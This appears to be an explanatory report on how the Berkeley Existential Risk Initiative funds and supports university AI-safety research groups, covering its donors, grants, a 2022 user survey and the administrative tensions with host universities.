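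In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $3.8 million for BERI and six projects for which BERI receives the money, including $786,000 in matching pledges. That is about five times what it recommended for Ashgro's projects in the same round. The largest share, $1.6 million, was for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Another $580,000, mostly a matching pledge, was for ILINA, a programme for African researchers.

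### Who pays for the free services

University groups don't pay for BERI's staff time, which donors cover through general grants to the charity. SFF recommended $126,000 for this in 2024 and $549,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 so that BERI could accept more university groups in 2024.

For many groups, a donor who gives to BERI for one named collaboration pays the engineer. SFF recommended $57,000 in 2026 for BERI's work with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists an Open Philanthropy grant of $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads at MIT. Some groups in the trial programme may have had no such donor, in which case BERI would have had to pay for small purchases from its own funds.

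The service seems fairly cheap to provide. BERI reported management costs of $742,769 in 2023, but $389,745 of that was grant money it had returned. The remaining $353,024 was about 6 per cent of its programme spending, similar to the fees at Ashgro or Convergence Analysis. The percentage for university groups could be higher, because MATS had its own directors and probably needed less help per dollar spent.

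Sponsored projects may not get the same terms. BERI's home page lists no price for sponsorship, so a team would have to ask. The charity earned $279,826 from services in 2023, so it was charging for some of its work.

### The January 2022 survey

In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. It chose mainly people it had helped recently, 47 of them in 2021, and added some who had worked closely with it before then. It received 28 replies.

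On average, respondents said that 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 per cent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. BERI presumably made little difference to the remaining 11 per cent or so. Respondents also said that BERI had made an average of 1 per cent of projects slower or more difficult. Only 23 people answered that question; 22 said zero and one said 20 per cent.

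Most comments were positive. One respondent praised BERI for simple help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another wasn't sure they could have set up their organisation without it. The complaints were mild, and one respondent wanted there to be more of BERI. But one person lost BERI's help after leaving an organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere. A researcher who depends on BERI because their university is slow can lose the support of both by changing jobs.

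BERI asked people who had received its free help whether the help was useful, and those who liked it were probably more willing to reply. If none of the 30 people who didn't answer had a project that depended on BERI, the average would fall from 35 to 17 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, but the survey results don't rule it out.

The percentages also give each person equal weight, however many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had one project, which needed BERI, and another had ten projects, of which one did. Their answers would be 100 per cent and 10 per cent, an average of 55 per cent, although only two of the 11 projects depended on BERI. BERI acknowledges this problem in a footnote. Project size doesn't count either, so buying a laptop could carry as much weight as hiring an engineer for a year.

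Even so, the answers are plausible. Respondents more often credited BERI with saving time than with making a project possible, as one would expect from a charity that mostly buys things and signs contracts. They were also describing purchases and hires they had recently tried to make, so they had some idea of what the university would have done instead. The low figure for harm is harder to trust, because people BERI had served badly had less reason to fill in its survey.

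### One project, two grants

Open Philanthropy has funded research on AI risk management through BERI and Berkeley at the same time. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 to BERI in February 2024 to develop risk management frameworks and analyze AI standards. These frameworks and standards give AI developers procedures for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of their systems. Open Philanthropy also made a grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work.

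BERI already employed someone suited to this. Its best-paid employee in 2023 was Anthony Barrett, a senior policy analyst who worked with the Berkeley centre on standards for general-purpose AI. His pay and benefits came to $204,787, so $713,000 would fund an analyst at that level for about three and a half years. BERI could set the salary and contract length without fitting the post into Berkeley's job grades. The centre could pay its own staff and publish the results under the university's name, which probably matters to the companies and standards bodies the results are meant to persuade.

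This arrangement creates extra paperwork, because the two recipients sign separate agreements, keep separate accounts and report separately to the funder. If the analyst needs less money than expected and the centre needs more, the project's leaders can't just move the difference from one account to the other. They also have to make sure that BERI and Berkeley don't both charge for the same conference.

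The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) used two 2025 grants from Open Philanthropy for a summer fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* lists a total of $380,800, of which about $245,000 was for the university, leaving about $136,000 for BERI. Because a fellowship lasts only a few weeks, it suits an outside charity that can book travel and pay people on short notice. In 2026 SFF recommended $329,000 for XLab and named BERI as the only receiving charity.

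### The donors behind the collaborations

BERI's early money came largely from people who already funded AI safety. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives these totals up to July 2022:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | More than $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | More than $3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | More than $1.6 million |
| FTX's Future Fund | $100,000 |
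| All others | About $5 million |

Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and SFF gave about 70 per cent of the total. The $5 million from others could include donors from outside the EA community, but there is no way to check. BERI's *Transparency* explains that the charity names only donors who have given permission and combines the other donations into one figure. Some of the unnamed donors never responded to BERI's request for permission, so they didn't necessarily want to be anonymous.

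Tax filings add little about who originally funded BERI. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* traces $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024, but 80 per cent came from three charities that run donor-advised funds. Silicon Valley Community Foundation alone paid $12.9 million. SFF keeps its donor-advised fund there, and much of Open Philanthropy's support for MATS probably came through the foundation too. Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.1 million to BERI for MATS in 2022, far more than any traced source other than the foundation gave that year.

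The Future of Life Institute, another established funder of AI safety, gave $365,000 in 2024 for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. Gifts through Network for Good, a donation website, came to $23,101.

BERI lets existing donors support academics in ways that would be slow or expensive through a grant to the university. Because the researchers keep their posts, they can still apply for government and foundation grants that require a university affiliation. A group that moved to an ordinary fiscal sponsor would lose that eligibility. However, the donor records don't identify any outside funder that supported a group because of BERI, and a foundation unfamiliar with AI safety has no obvious reason to fund a group because BERI buys its computers.

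The arrangement also limits how much damage a bad donor can do. In February 2024, BERI announced on the EA Forum that it had returned all the money it had accepted from FTX. Some of the $389,745 in grants it paid back in 2023 may have come from FTX. At Effective Ventures, a large enough claim from FTX's estate could have left every project without an employer. If such a claim had shut BERI down, the university groups would have lost its help and perhaps some donations, but most of the researchers would still have had jobs.

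### What a university may object to

A university's purchasing rules exist partly to stop professors from spending grants on their friends. If a professor asks BERI to hire a relative's company, the university's purchasing office won't see the contract. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it works in a small field where people hold several roles. Critch chaired its board while working as a researcher at CHAI, a group that BERI supported, and he had helped to direct Tallinn's grants. BERI's 2023 tax return lists him as unpaid, but a university could still reasonably want to know about these roles.

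BERI runs into problems when it pays someone who already has a university job. A full-time postdoctoral researcher who does extra programming for BERI may need the department's permission, and the department may suspect that BERI is paying for work the university already pays for. Foreign researchers have to be even more careful. For instance, BERI couldn't put a researcher with an H-1B visa on its payroll without filing its own petition. BERI avoids most of these problems by hiring people from outside the university.

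That raises the question of who owns their work. In the United States, a contractor generally keeps the copyright in what they write unless a contract transfers it. If an engineer contracted by BERI adds a component to the group's software, the engineer or BERI may own that component while the university claims the rest. The group might discover this only when a company wants to license the software. An agreement to publish everything under an open licence, made before the engineer starts, would prevent most disputes.

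Researchers with federal grants may also have to declare BERI's support. UC Riverside (2026) warned its staff that the NIH and the University of California define a "gift" differently, so they may classify the same funding differently. A professor may therefore have to report a donation to the NIH even if the university's gift office has no record of it.

The university also loses payments for indirect costs. If the $713,000 for risk management had gone to Berkeley under Coefficient Giving's present limit on those payments, the university would have kept about $65,000. An administrator could fairly complain that the group uses Berkeley's offices and reputation while its donors send the money elsewhere. But BERI hires the staff, checks the invoices and answers for the contracts, which might suit a department short of administrators.

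Asking the department is safer than assuming this, because the group needs the department's goodwill for office space, students and contract renewals, none of which BERI can supply. Founders Pledge's 2021 grants to BERI included money for FHI, but FHI's hiring freeze continued.
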